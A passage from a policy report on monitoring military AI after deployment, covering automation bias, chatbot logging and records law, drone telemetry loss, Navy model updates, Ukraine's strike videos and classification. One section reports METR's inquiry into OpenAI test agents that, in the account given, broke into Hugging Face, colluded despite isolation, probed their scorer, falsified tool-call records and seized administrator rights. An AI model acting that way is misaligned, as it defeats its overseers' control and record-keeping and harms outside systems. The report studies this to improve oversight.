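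Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake.

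The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The paper counts people as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and its 516 cadet rounds are close to the 524 expected if it had included every easier round with AI advice. The count therefore appears to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Approval logs similarly don't distinguish a reviewer who independently agrees with the AI from one who simply accepts its output.

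The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians and the cadets knew more about AI. Nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a threat when the AI raises no alert, as happens when a detector misses a target.

Evidence on serving personnel is even thinner. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were cadets, who are still training to be officers. They cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military, but it was about trust in AI, not how many planted errors participants caught. It is therefore still unknown how often experienced targeting officers catch an AI's mistakes.

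The aircraft task also differs from current targeting software in ways that could make over-reliance worse in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer often sees the AI's proposal first. The advice was also only "friend" or "enemy", whereas generative models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which Kane and Chaudhry warn may lead operators to defer to them too readily.

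### What logs can prove about judgment

Logs can prove that information was available to a crew or that someone dismissed a warning. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing, but investigators needed interviews and an understanding of stress to explain the crew's mistake. Similarly, a log could confirm whether commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, but not whether they had considered the risk.

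Logs cannot prove that a reviewer understood the evidence or would have rejected a bad target, but the owner can compare live logs with the results of exercises. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when they spend two minutes on each proposal, but spend only 15 seconds in live operations, the owner has good reason to doubt that they still catch 90 percent. This comparison works best when reviewers are not judged on review time, because those who know that their commander checks it can leave each file open for longer.

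## What can be seen of chatbots and agents on military networks?

A chatbot can leave a fuller record than most military AI, because it runs on a network the government controls and works mostly in text, which takes little storage space. The network's owner can keep every question and every answer. An answer is much harder to follow once somebody copies it into a slide, an email or an order.

### Who uses them, and for what

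When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the Department used generative AI, mostly models built in-house, according to an official whom Harper quotes. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil.

Chatbots on military networks are used mostly for office work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that staff can build custom assistants for repetitive jobs such as travel forms. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* allows Marines to upload files, ask questions about them and search the web. They may enter controlled unclassified information, but not classified, medical or personally identifiable information.

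The published counts don't always agree. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 1.5 million daily users in June, three times the 500,000 near-daily users that the official counted in September. The June figure probably includes everyone who had ever used the platform. In April an official said that staff had created 100,000 agents, but a press release on 1 May put the number deployed at "hundreds of thousands", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

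Much less is public about the classified networks. The same press release announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for Impact Levels 6 and 7. Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks*, written before Oracle joined the list, described the companies as cleared. DefenseScoop could not establish which of them were already fully authorised, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. In September officials still described the move to secret and top-secret networks as a plan. Until the agreements, Anthropic's Claude, used through the software company Palantir, was the only one of GenAI.mil's original partner models in classified use.

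All these numbers measure adoption, not whether the answers were right. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts on GenAI.mil by May 2026, or about 44 per person and two a week. Constantin noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or other assessment of the platform's output.

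The Department's targets also favour adoption. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to measure usage and "mission impact", and to base future funding mainly on those metrics. Mission impact could include accuracy, but the strategy does not define the term. Usage is far easier to measure, and a model that always gives a fluent answer may attract more users than one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

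Outside tests cannot fill the gap. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so it covers older models. It also tests answers from memory, which are a poor guide to how well a model summarises a document it is given.

### What the network owner can log

When an officer asks about an uploaded file, the software finds passages that seem relevant, passes them to the model with the question and displays the answer. The owner can record who asked and when, along with the prompt, the passages, the model version and the answer. If the model uses another program, such as a database, the owner can also record this "tool call" and its result. The Marine Corps message mentions persistent chat histories, so GenAI.mil evidently stores at least the conversations.

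How long such material must be kept depends on which rule applies. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires the owners of Army systems to capture prompts, outputs, revisions and feedback, and states that the public can request those that qualify as government records. But GenAI.mil belongs to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, so it is unclear whether the Army's rule covers the platform's own logs.

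The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) is looser. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or answer may become one if, for example, staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system for official use. Even then, if staff used the record to create a later one, it counts as "intermediary" and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later one exists.

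This test is difficult to apply from a log, because whether a chat counts as a record depends largely on what people did with the answer, which the log does not contain. An agency that deletes its logs on a schedule may therefore delete some that it should have kept. GSA, which runs the shared government platform USAi, says each agency's administrator can see the interaction logs for a limited time before the system deletes them automatically.

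According to ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, a 2014 directive on national security systems requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, screens and the full content of applications, including chats. Such recordings could show an analyst copying a paragraph from a chatbot into a briefing. However, their purpose is to detect insider threats, such as spying and leaks, and to support authorised investigations, so the people who evaluate a model's accuracy may never see them.

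An older Federal News Network article, *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*, explains that the government required user activity monitoring on classified networks but had no equivalent directive for unclassified ones, where most users are. If that is still so, an investigator may find it easier to trace a pasted paragraph on a secret network than on GenAI.mil.

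### An invented fact in a briefing

Suppose an intelligence analyst on a secret network asks a model to summarise 12 reports about a river crossing. One report mentions that engineers inspected the bridge. The model's summary adds that the engineers rated it for 60-tonne vehicles, a claim that appears in none of the reports. The analyst copies the summary into a briefing.

| Step | What records may exist | Who could notice |
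|---|---|---|
| The model writes the summary | The prompt, the 12 reports and the answer | The analyst, by looking for the rating in the reports |
| The analyst pastes it into a slide | The chat log ends here. Screen recordings may show the paste | A supervisor who asks where the rating came from |
| An officer briefs the commander | The slide, with no link to the chat | An engineer in the room who knows that nobody calculated a rating |
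| The commander sends tanks across the bridge | The order and the route | Engineers who check the bridge before the tanks arrive |
| The tanks cross safely | Vehicle positions | Probably nobody, because the crossing seems to confirm the rating |

The analyst has the best chance of catching the error at the first step, with both the summary and the reports at hand. But checking the summary against all 12 reports would take up the time it was meant to save. Asking a second model might help. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that users can now get a second and third opinion. If the second model's summary omits the rating, the analyst has a reason to check the reports. Agreement between the models wouldn't prove the rating correct, because both may have misread the same ambiguous sentence.

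The commander might also choose another route, and then nothing would test the claim. A week later, an analyst in another unit uploads the briefing and asks about the bridge. The model correctly reports that the briefing gives a rating of 60 tonnes. Software that compares answers with their source documents would find no fault, because the invented rating now appears in one. The original chat could show that the rating had no source, but it might qualify as an intermediary record, which the unit could have destroyed once the briefing existed.

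Some AI-written text goes outside the military, including the reports to Congress that Hale describes. A congressional aide who finds a wrong number in such a report cannot tell whether a person or a model introduced it.

The log makes it possible to measure how often the model's summaries depart from their sources, because a checker can compare the stored summaries and sources at any time. Checking for tanks that a detector missed, by contrast, requires searching the ground again. If about 5 percent of summaries contain an invented fact, a random sample of about 1,800 would give the rate to within 1 percentage point. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 300 hours, a modest effort for a platform with more than a million users. The check would not show whether the sources were true or whether anyone acted on the mistakes.

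### Why agents are harder to follow

An agent may take dozens of steps between a request and a result. A logistics officer might ask one to find out which vehicles in a battalion need new tracks, check the stock at three depots and order what is missing. The agent reads maintenance reports, searches a parts database, compares dates and submits an order. If it misreads one report, the order can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

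Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers, that evaluators have to examine an agent's whole run. Failures often come from the way the planning, memory and tools interact, even when each part works. The same request can also lead to different steps the next day, so a repeat test may not reproduce the failure.

The evidence may also be spread over several systems. The agent's platform logs the order, the parts database logs a search, and the depot logs a delivery. If the agent works through the officer's account, the depot's log may contain only the officer's name. An investigator who sees that log alone would conclude that a person placed the order.

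Many of the agents on GenAI.mil are probably little more than saved instructions for filling in a form. But the Department's Agent Network project aims to put agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In the strategy, the project's scope runs from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The project's first demonstration was due in July, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the Department missed that deadline for its priority projects and has not reported on their status.

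### What METR learned from OpenAI's records

The most detailed public account of how outsiders investigate agents comes from a civilian case. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, describes what two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's premises.

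OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and a copy of a message board the agents had improvised. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The reasoning suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. The investigators would have found this much harder to establish from a list of commands alone.

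At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. To test whether it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. A military evaluator could use the same method to check whether a programme office has handed over all the relevant logs.

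The logs were not entirely reliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also reported that by 19 July, a day before it copied the message board for investigators, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the board. An owner should therefore store logs where agents can't reach them, and compare an agent's transcript with the logs of the systems it used.

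No team could have read all the material in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR's agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had misled it.

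METR's main findings about what happened are still fairly strong, because the investigators could trace messages between the board and the transcripts. Its conclusions about motives are less certain, because they depend more on excerpts and summaries that the AI assistants selected.

OpenAI also defined the scope of the investigation, which left out its safeguards and a later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate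 the worst, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Could the same inquiry happen on a secret network?

An investigation of this kind could take place on a secret network, and the investigators would have some advantages. The Department can order its staff to hand over logs and answer questions, while METR depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Recordings of keystrokes and screens might also show what people did with an agent's output.

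The investigators would need clearances, permission to see the particular mission, a capable model on the same network to read the logs, and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute, whereas the Department's AI chief complains of a shortage of capacity for ordinary use. If only one vendor's model were available on the network, investigators might have to use it to examine its own behavior.

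The logs might also lack the most revealing evidence, the full text of the model's reasoning. Vendors of commercial models often show customers only a summary, so the government may not hold the full text even when the model runs on its network. The logs would also have to be kept until someone asked for them. METR's team arrived more than two weeks after the attack, and a system with a short deletion schedule might have erased the evidence by then.

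The White House memorandum NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. Investigators could use such a range to rerun an agent's task on copies of the systems involved. The results would probably stay classified, so outsiders might learn only that an inquiry had taken place.

### New models within 30 days

The January strategy makes deployment within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying models. NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but its public text doesn't specify a number of days.

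Deployment has been slower in practice, at least for new vendors. The Department announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and did so on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. Adding a new company's product is a bigger step than updating one already on the platform, so the delay does not show how quickly the Department can replace one Gemini model with the next.

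The requirement limits how long the Department may wait, and vendors decide how often models change. Models can change too quickly for the Department to compare one with the next. Suppose checkers review 200 summaries a month, and the old model invents a fact in 5 percent of them and the new one in 3 percent. The checkers would find about 10 errors one month and 6 the next, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reliably telling the two models apart would take about 1,500 summaries from each, or seven and a half months of checking per model. If the vendor releases a model every three months, the Department will have replaced each one long before the checkers finish. The Department's test manual excludes generative AI, so it offers no standard baseline.

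Stored logs offer a partial solution. The owner can give the new model the logged prompts and documents and compare its answers with the old model's before anyone relies on it. Using the same tasks removes one source of chance variation, and the owner can build up a fixed set of cases with verified answers. The set will slowly go out of date because staff change what they ask as models improve.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because each step depends on what other systems returned at the time. A parts database that listed 40 tracks in June may list none in September, so a new model that makes a different decision may be responding to different data. Research offers limited help, since of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave and only 14 with whether test results remain valid over time. Replacing a model can also change the behaviour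 of every agent that staff have built on it, including agents whose creators have since moved to another post.

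## What is lost when a system works without a connection?

A chatbot on a staff network can leave a record of every answer. A model aboard a drone or an undersea vehicle often runs without a connection to its owner, so if it makes a mistake, the evidence may exist only on the vehicle. Most models on these vehicles are small object-recognition models, because the vehicles have little computing power and some vendors refuse to run their large models on devices.

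### Why vehicles lose contact

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Distance weakens a signal, and hills or the horizon block it. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres, so submerged vehicles usually communicate by sound, which carries at most a few tens of kilobits per second over useful distances. At 10 kilobits per second, sending a vehicle a new 100-megabyte model would take about 22 hours. Crews also switch off working radios, because the enemy can locate a transmitter and fire at it.

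In Ukraine, the link often fails just when the software takes over. The Kyiv Independent describes "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot selects an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming breaks the connection. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot said that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. The owner can log which object the pilot selected, but there may be no picture of the error if the software then switches from a tank to a burnt-out wreck beside it.

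Telemetry can also help the enemy. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russia intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The video shows how the drone locks on to a target and continues after losing its signal. Encryption prevents this kind of interception, but many cheap drones transmit unencrypted analogue video.

### What happens to the telemetry

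When a link is weak, the onboard software can drop data, send a summary, or store everything for later. If the vehicle is destroyed, the owner loses any data the vehicle had not sent.

A camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 4.5 gigabytes of video in a two-hour sortie. A link of 64 kilobits per second that stays open for ten minutes carries 4.8 megabytes, which is about 0.1 percent of the video, or less than eight seconds of it. Sending the whole video over that link would take six and a half days.

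The same 4.8 megabytes could hold 24,000 records of 200 bytes, each giving the time, position, label and confidence of one detection. An analyst could tell from those records whether the model had suddenly begun to label many more objects as tanks, but would need pictures to check whether the objects were tanks. The link could carry only 48 still images of 100 kilobytes each.

People can check detections during a mission if the link allows it. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026) announced that the company now runs target recognition on board its autonomous underwater vehicles. A reviewer who receives only the detections cannot find what the model missed, so each vehicle should also send some randomly chosen frames. Ten frames from each of 500 flights would make a sample of 5,000, though most would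 probably show empty ground or water.

Storing the data preserves the full video if the vehicle returns before its memory is overwritten. However, if a vehicle stays away for 30 days, others with the same fault may repeat its mistakes during that time. The delay also makes it harder to match records from different sources, because clocks drift. An uncorrected clock that gains 10 parts per million is 26 seconds fast after 30 days. A boat travelling at 15 metres per second covers 390 metres in 26 seconds, so an analyst comparing the vehicle's log with a drone's video could identify the wrong boat.

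### Why the vehicles that return can mislead

Suppose 100 drones take off and 60 return, and 6 of those show a fault in the software that estimates their height. The observed fault rate is 6/60, or 10 percent. If 20 of the 40 lost drones had the same fault, the true rate is 26/100, or 26 percent. An owner who knows nothing about the lost drones can say only that the rate is between 6 percent (if none of them had the fault) and 46 percent (if all of them did).

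In this example, 77 percent of the faulty drones were lost, compared with 27 percent of the sound ones. The more often a fault makes drones crash, the less often the owner sees it in the drones that return. Flying more drones would not correct this, because if 1,000 took off and 600 returned, about 10 percent of those 600 would still have the fault. The confidence interval would only be narrower, and so more misleading.

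Short status messages can narrow the range. Suppose 30 of the 40 lost drones sent a final message, and 15 of those messages reported the fault. The true rate must then lie between 21 and 31 percent. The messages can report only faults that the drone's own software can detect, so they would help with a broken sensor but not with a tractor misclassified as a tank.

Drones built to explode on impact can produce the opposite bias, because the ones left to examine are often those that failed to explode or never reached a target.

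### Flight and mission recorders

Airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash. A modern recorder stores at least 25 hours of flight data and can withstand an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. The US Navy's F/A-18 fighter has a recorder that separates from the aircraft in an accident and floats. Such recorders can preserve data from the last seconds of a flight, but only the quantities that engineers chose to record. An investigator would also need the camera images and the model's outputs to establish why a recognition system failed.

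Ships have room for much larger recorders. The Navy received its first Data Edge Collection Kit in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). The kit gathers thousands of hours of sensor data at sea and processes them on board into a form developers can use. It also manages satellite bandwidth and delivers new software over the air, as HSToday's *U.S. Navy’s New AI Data Engine Turns Ships Into Self-Learning Platforms* reports. The kit is mainly meant for improving AI systems. Evaluators could also use its recordings to replay a mistake, but only if it keeps the raw data and each model's outputs from the time.

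A crash-proof recorder is poorly suited to a small attack drone because it would take up weight needed for the battery or explosive. The wreck also usually ends up in enemy territory. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes how a Ukrainian unit examined a Russian drone with autonomous guidance after electronic warfare brought it down in the Kherson region. Encryption might have prevented the Ukrainians from reading the drone's memory, but the Russian owner still would not have recovered the data.

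### What a vehicle can check on board

Some checks need neither a connection nor ground truth. Naveed and colleagues cite a survey of robot vision that groups these checks into comparisons with past experience, searches for inconsistencies, and estimates of confidence.

A drone's software can compare each image with a statistical summary of the training images and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Engineers call these inputs out-of-distribution data, which include new objects, corrupted images and deliberate attacks. The software can also track average confidence, since a fall from 90 to 60 percent within ten minutes suggests fog or a dirty lens. It can run several models and record when they disagree, and it can apply fixed limits, for example by rejecting any "tank" that is 30 metres long or moves at 200 kilometres an hour.

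ODIN, a detector of unusual images that Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, shows how well the first kind of check can work in a laboratory. The simplest such detector rejects an image if the model's confidence in its top label is low. ODIN first rescales the model's scores, then alters the image very slightly to raise the top score. This tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. In one test, with a model trained to recognize ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the researchers set both detectors to accept 95 percent of familiar images. ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of the unfamiliar images, compared with 34.7 percent for the simple detector.

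Even that performance would produce many false alarms in the field. If a drone's camera records 10,000 objects, of which 100 are unfamiliar, ODIN would flag about 96 of the unfamiliar objects and 5 percent of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495. Only 16 percent of the alarms would be correct, and sending a picture for each alarm would take 12 times the capacity of the ten-minute link. ODIN's settings also have to be tuned with examples of unfamiliar images, which an owner can't have for an enemy vehicle that nobody has photographed yet.

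Disagreement between models can be a better guide. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several ways to estimate confidence on images that they made progressively worse, for instance by blurring them. Combining separately trained models gave the best results overall, and five models were enough for most of the benefit. But every method's confidence estimates became less reliable as the images got worse. Five models also need roughly five times the computing power of one, which a small drone may not have.

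The most serious failure is a model that is confidently wrong, because it may not set off any of these alarms. The experimental Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence while mostly wrong would not have triggered an alarm set for confidence below 70 percent. Several models trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake, so comparing their answers may not reveal it. A tractor under a camouflage net can be the size of a tank and move at a plausible speed, so fixed limits on size and speed would not catch a model that mistook it for one. On-board checks can warn an owner that conditions have changed, but they cannot measure the model's error rate.

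### The Pentagon's advice on autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance, a method that could also help after deployment. A separate program with fixed rules monitors the vehicle and can take control from the AI. If the AI steers a drone towards a zone occupied by friendly troops, the program can turn the drone back without any information about why the AI took that course. The program also logs events for analysis after the mission.

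Runtime assurance can prevent some accidents that nobody can observe. It cannot catch an error that stays within its limits, such as an attack on a tractor in an area where attacks are allowed. According to the guidebook, a safe boundary with many dimensions is difficult to define and to check in real time, and the monitoring uses computing power. If jamming prevents the drone from determining its position, runtime assurance cannot reliably enforce a limit on a map.

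The other method is "cognitive instrumentation", which records sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. If a drone attacked a tractor, these records could help investigators establish whether the lens was dirty, the recognition model mislabelled the object, or the planning software chose the wrong target. Investigators could not distinguish these causes using only a log of the drone's route.

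Cognitive instrumentation produces so much data that the guidebook warns of overload, and a disconnected vehicle can send very little of it. The guidebook also says that the records may not be enough to explain an AI component and that resources for the method are lacking. Its advice is not binding, so a programme can field a vehicle without either method.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy has used commercial software to shorten the time between finding an error and correcting it. In 2022, it began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The project covers models that help uncrewed undersea vehicles find mines with sonar and cameras.

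The software lets the Navy monitor how different models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*). One supplier, Fiddler AI, says its part of the system compares new sensor data with the training data and supports analysis after a mission. Its *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* illustrates this with sonar images of planes that a model misclassifies as ships.

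The published results mostly concern speed. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that retraining a model now takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and that putting it on the vehicles takes 6 days instead of 6 months. ExecutiveBiz reports a 97 percent cut in update time at an exercise in autumn 2023. A 97 percent cut from six months leaves five or six days, so the two accounts roughly agree. But Domino sells the software and DIU ran the project, so both have an interest in its success. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment for Stone's article.

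According to gCaptain, a DIU official said AMMO had helped halve the time needed to search the seabed for mines. A search can become faster because the model raises fewer false alarms, or because it misses more mines and gives the crew less to inspect. The Navy could tell which by laying dummy mines in known positions, but the published accounts of the project include no detection rates.

Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz within a week instead of a year. That may be true of the software, but somebody must first collect and label sonar images from the strait. The seabed matters too. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, says that recognition software built for uniform seabeds performs worse in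 coastal waters full of marine life. A diver or another vehicle may have to inspect an object before anyone can label it as a mine or a rock.

Before AMMO, new recognition software had to wait until a vehicle surfaced and underwent hardware maintenance. Domino says the project separated the software and hardware schedules. Sending a large model to a submerged vehicle is still impractical because of the limits of underwater acoustic communication. AMMO lets the Navy learn faster from vehicles that return, but it does not recover data from those that sink or reveal mines that no one found.

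The Navy now wants to apply a similar cycle much more widely. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the Navy's July 2026 AI strategy sets out a five-step process for turning data into military results. GovCIO's *Navy CTO* reports that the process includes moving data out of areas where communications are poor or blocked and feeding results back to the start. The strategy's main measure is the average time from data to effect, not accuracy.

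### Ukraine's drone video

Ukraine films the results of many attacks that destroy the attacking drone. In one strike in April 2026, the attack drone's video cut out as the drone reached a Russian soldier, and a surveillance drone then filmed the body, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). The unit submitted both videos to a government programme that awards points for strikes. Units can exchange these points for more drones. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. A separate state fund verifies the results, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*.

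The programme has produced an unusually large record of outcomes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results* counts 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, including 62,000 on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy ones. Drones hit more than a million targets in roughly the first seven months of 2026, according to the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*.

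Calculating a success rate requires counting failed attempts, which a count of hits leaves out. One million hits would mean that half the drones succeeded if units launched 2 million, but only a fifth if they launched 5 million. Units earn points for hits, so they have little reason to submit videos of misses. Some hits also go unconfirmed because smoke hides the target or the second drone loses its own link. The videos may not show whether a pilot or the software was steering at the end, so an evaluator would need a record of when the link failed and which version of the software was running.

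Developers also use the verified videos to train AI models, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, so the selective labels problem affects training too. Ordinary surveillance footage can help, since it also covers places where nobody attacked.

More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones collect many terabytes of such footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. If each drone recorded one hour at 5 megabits per second, the total would be about 20 terabytes, and more than 1,100 people would each need an eight-hour shift to watch it all at normal speed. Developers told the outlet that the quality is uneven, the data are often scattered across units and databases, and cleaning and labelling are among the most expensive parts of the work.

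The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes detection software that was trained on 5 million labelled frames, processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70 percent of all enemy targets. The ministry does not explain how it counted the targets that the software missed. If people counted them in the same videos, the figure leaves out every target that was too well hidden for those people to see.

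### Different versions in the field at once

Connected systems can receive a new model almost immediately. During a naval exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, US helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors that supplied data to SensorMAX, an AI system for finding submarines. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin, operators on the ground retrained the models on new sounds within minutes and sent the results to the helicopter and the fleet by encrypted link (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). A submerged vehicle would have kept its old model until it surfaced.

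Faster updates can increase the number of versions in use. If the Navy releases a model every six days and some vehicles stay at sea for 30 days, up to six versions may be running at once. With a release every six months, there would rarely be more than two.

Mixing results from two versions of a model can lead its owner to the wrong conclusion. In an invented example, the Navy sends its newest model mainly to the most difficult waters and tests both versions with dummy mines.

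| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Open seabed | 90 of 100 mines found (90%) | 19 of 20 found (95%) |
| Cluttered coast | 10 of 20 found (50%) | 60 of 100 found (60%) |
| Both together | 100 of 120 found (83%) | 79 of 120 found (66%) |

The new version has the higher detection rate in both places but the lower rate overall, because it was used mostly on the cluttered coast. An owner who looked only at the totals might withdraw the better model. To avoid this, every detection record needs the model version, the location and the conditions. Splitting the results this way leaves fewer cases in each group, so the estimates become less certain. It also does not replace the missing records of lost vehicles.

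The military can order every unit to stop using a faulty model, which is one of its advantages over a civilian vendor, but a submerged vehicle cannot receive the order. The owner could give each model an expiry date, after which the vehicle switches to a simpler mode or comes home. If the limit were ten days, a vehicle could still run a model for up to ten days after the Navy withdrew it. A vehicle on a 30-day mission would also have to spend the last 20 days in the simpler mode or cut the mission short.

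## What does classification keep from testers and overseers?

A classified record still exists, whereas the evidence aboard a drone is usually lost when the drone sinks. But the people allowed to read the record often have no reason to connect it with an AI system, and the people who maintain the system may not know there is a record to request.

### How classification divides information

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret. To read it, a person needs both a clearance for that level and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Intelligence agencies also put material that could expose a source or a method, such as a tapped cable, into compartments, each with its own list of readers. Two officers with top-secret clearances may therefore be unable to read each other's files.

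In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE set out rules for the US Air Force that still influence the design of secure networks. Users may read files at or below their own level but may not write to files below it, which stops someone from pasting a top-secret paragraph into a secret file. Data therefore move up easily, sometimes through a "data diode", an optical link with a transmitter on the lower network and a receiver on the higher one. Data can move down only after someone with the authority to release them decides what the lower network may hold.

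Classification rules are a particular problem for monitoring because monitoring depends on compiling records. Officials can classify a collection more highly than any item in it if the items together reveal something new. An enemy would learn little from one missed tank, but could work out the conditions in which the model fails from a list of 500, with the weather, distance and camouflage for each. Such a list may be the most useful record for correcting the model, but also be classified so highly that few people can read it.

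### A decoy that stays in the training data

Suppose an image model on a secret network searches satellite pictures for missile launchers. It marks one, an officer approves the target, and an aircraft destroys it. Video shows a burning object of the right size, so analysts record a destroyed launcher and the model's owner counts a correct detection.

Two weeks later, an intelligence agency intercepts a call in which an enemy supply officer orders a replacement for the inflatable launcher lost at that site. The transcript is top secret and compartmented because it would reveal which phone the agency is tapping. The agency's analysts, whose job is to count launchers, lower their estimate of how many real ones the enemy has lost. They can look up the strike because reports from the secret network flow up to theirs, but the strike report does not mention an AI model.

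The team that maintains the model sees no error. At the next retraining, it uses the picture of the decoy as an example of a launcher, so the new version may mistake decoys for launchers more often. If 15 of the 90 launchers confirmed in 100 strikes were also decoys, the owner records a precision of 90 percent when the true figure is 75 percent.

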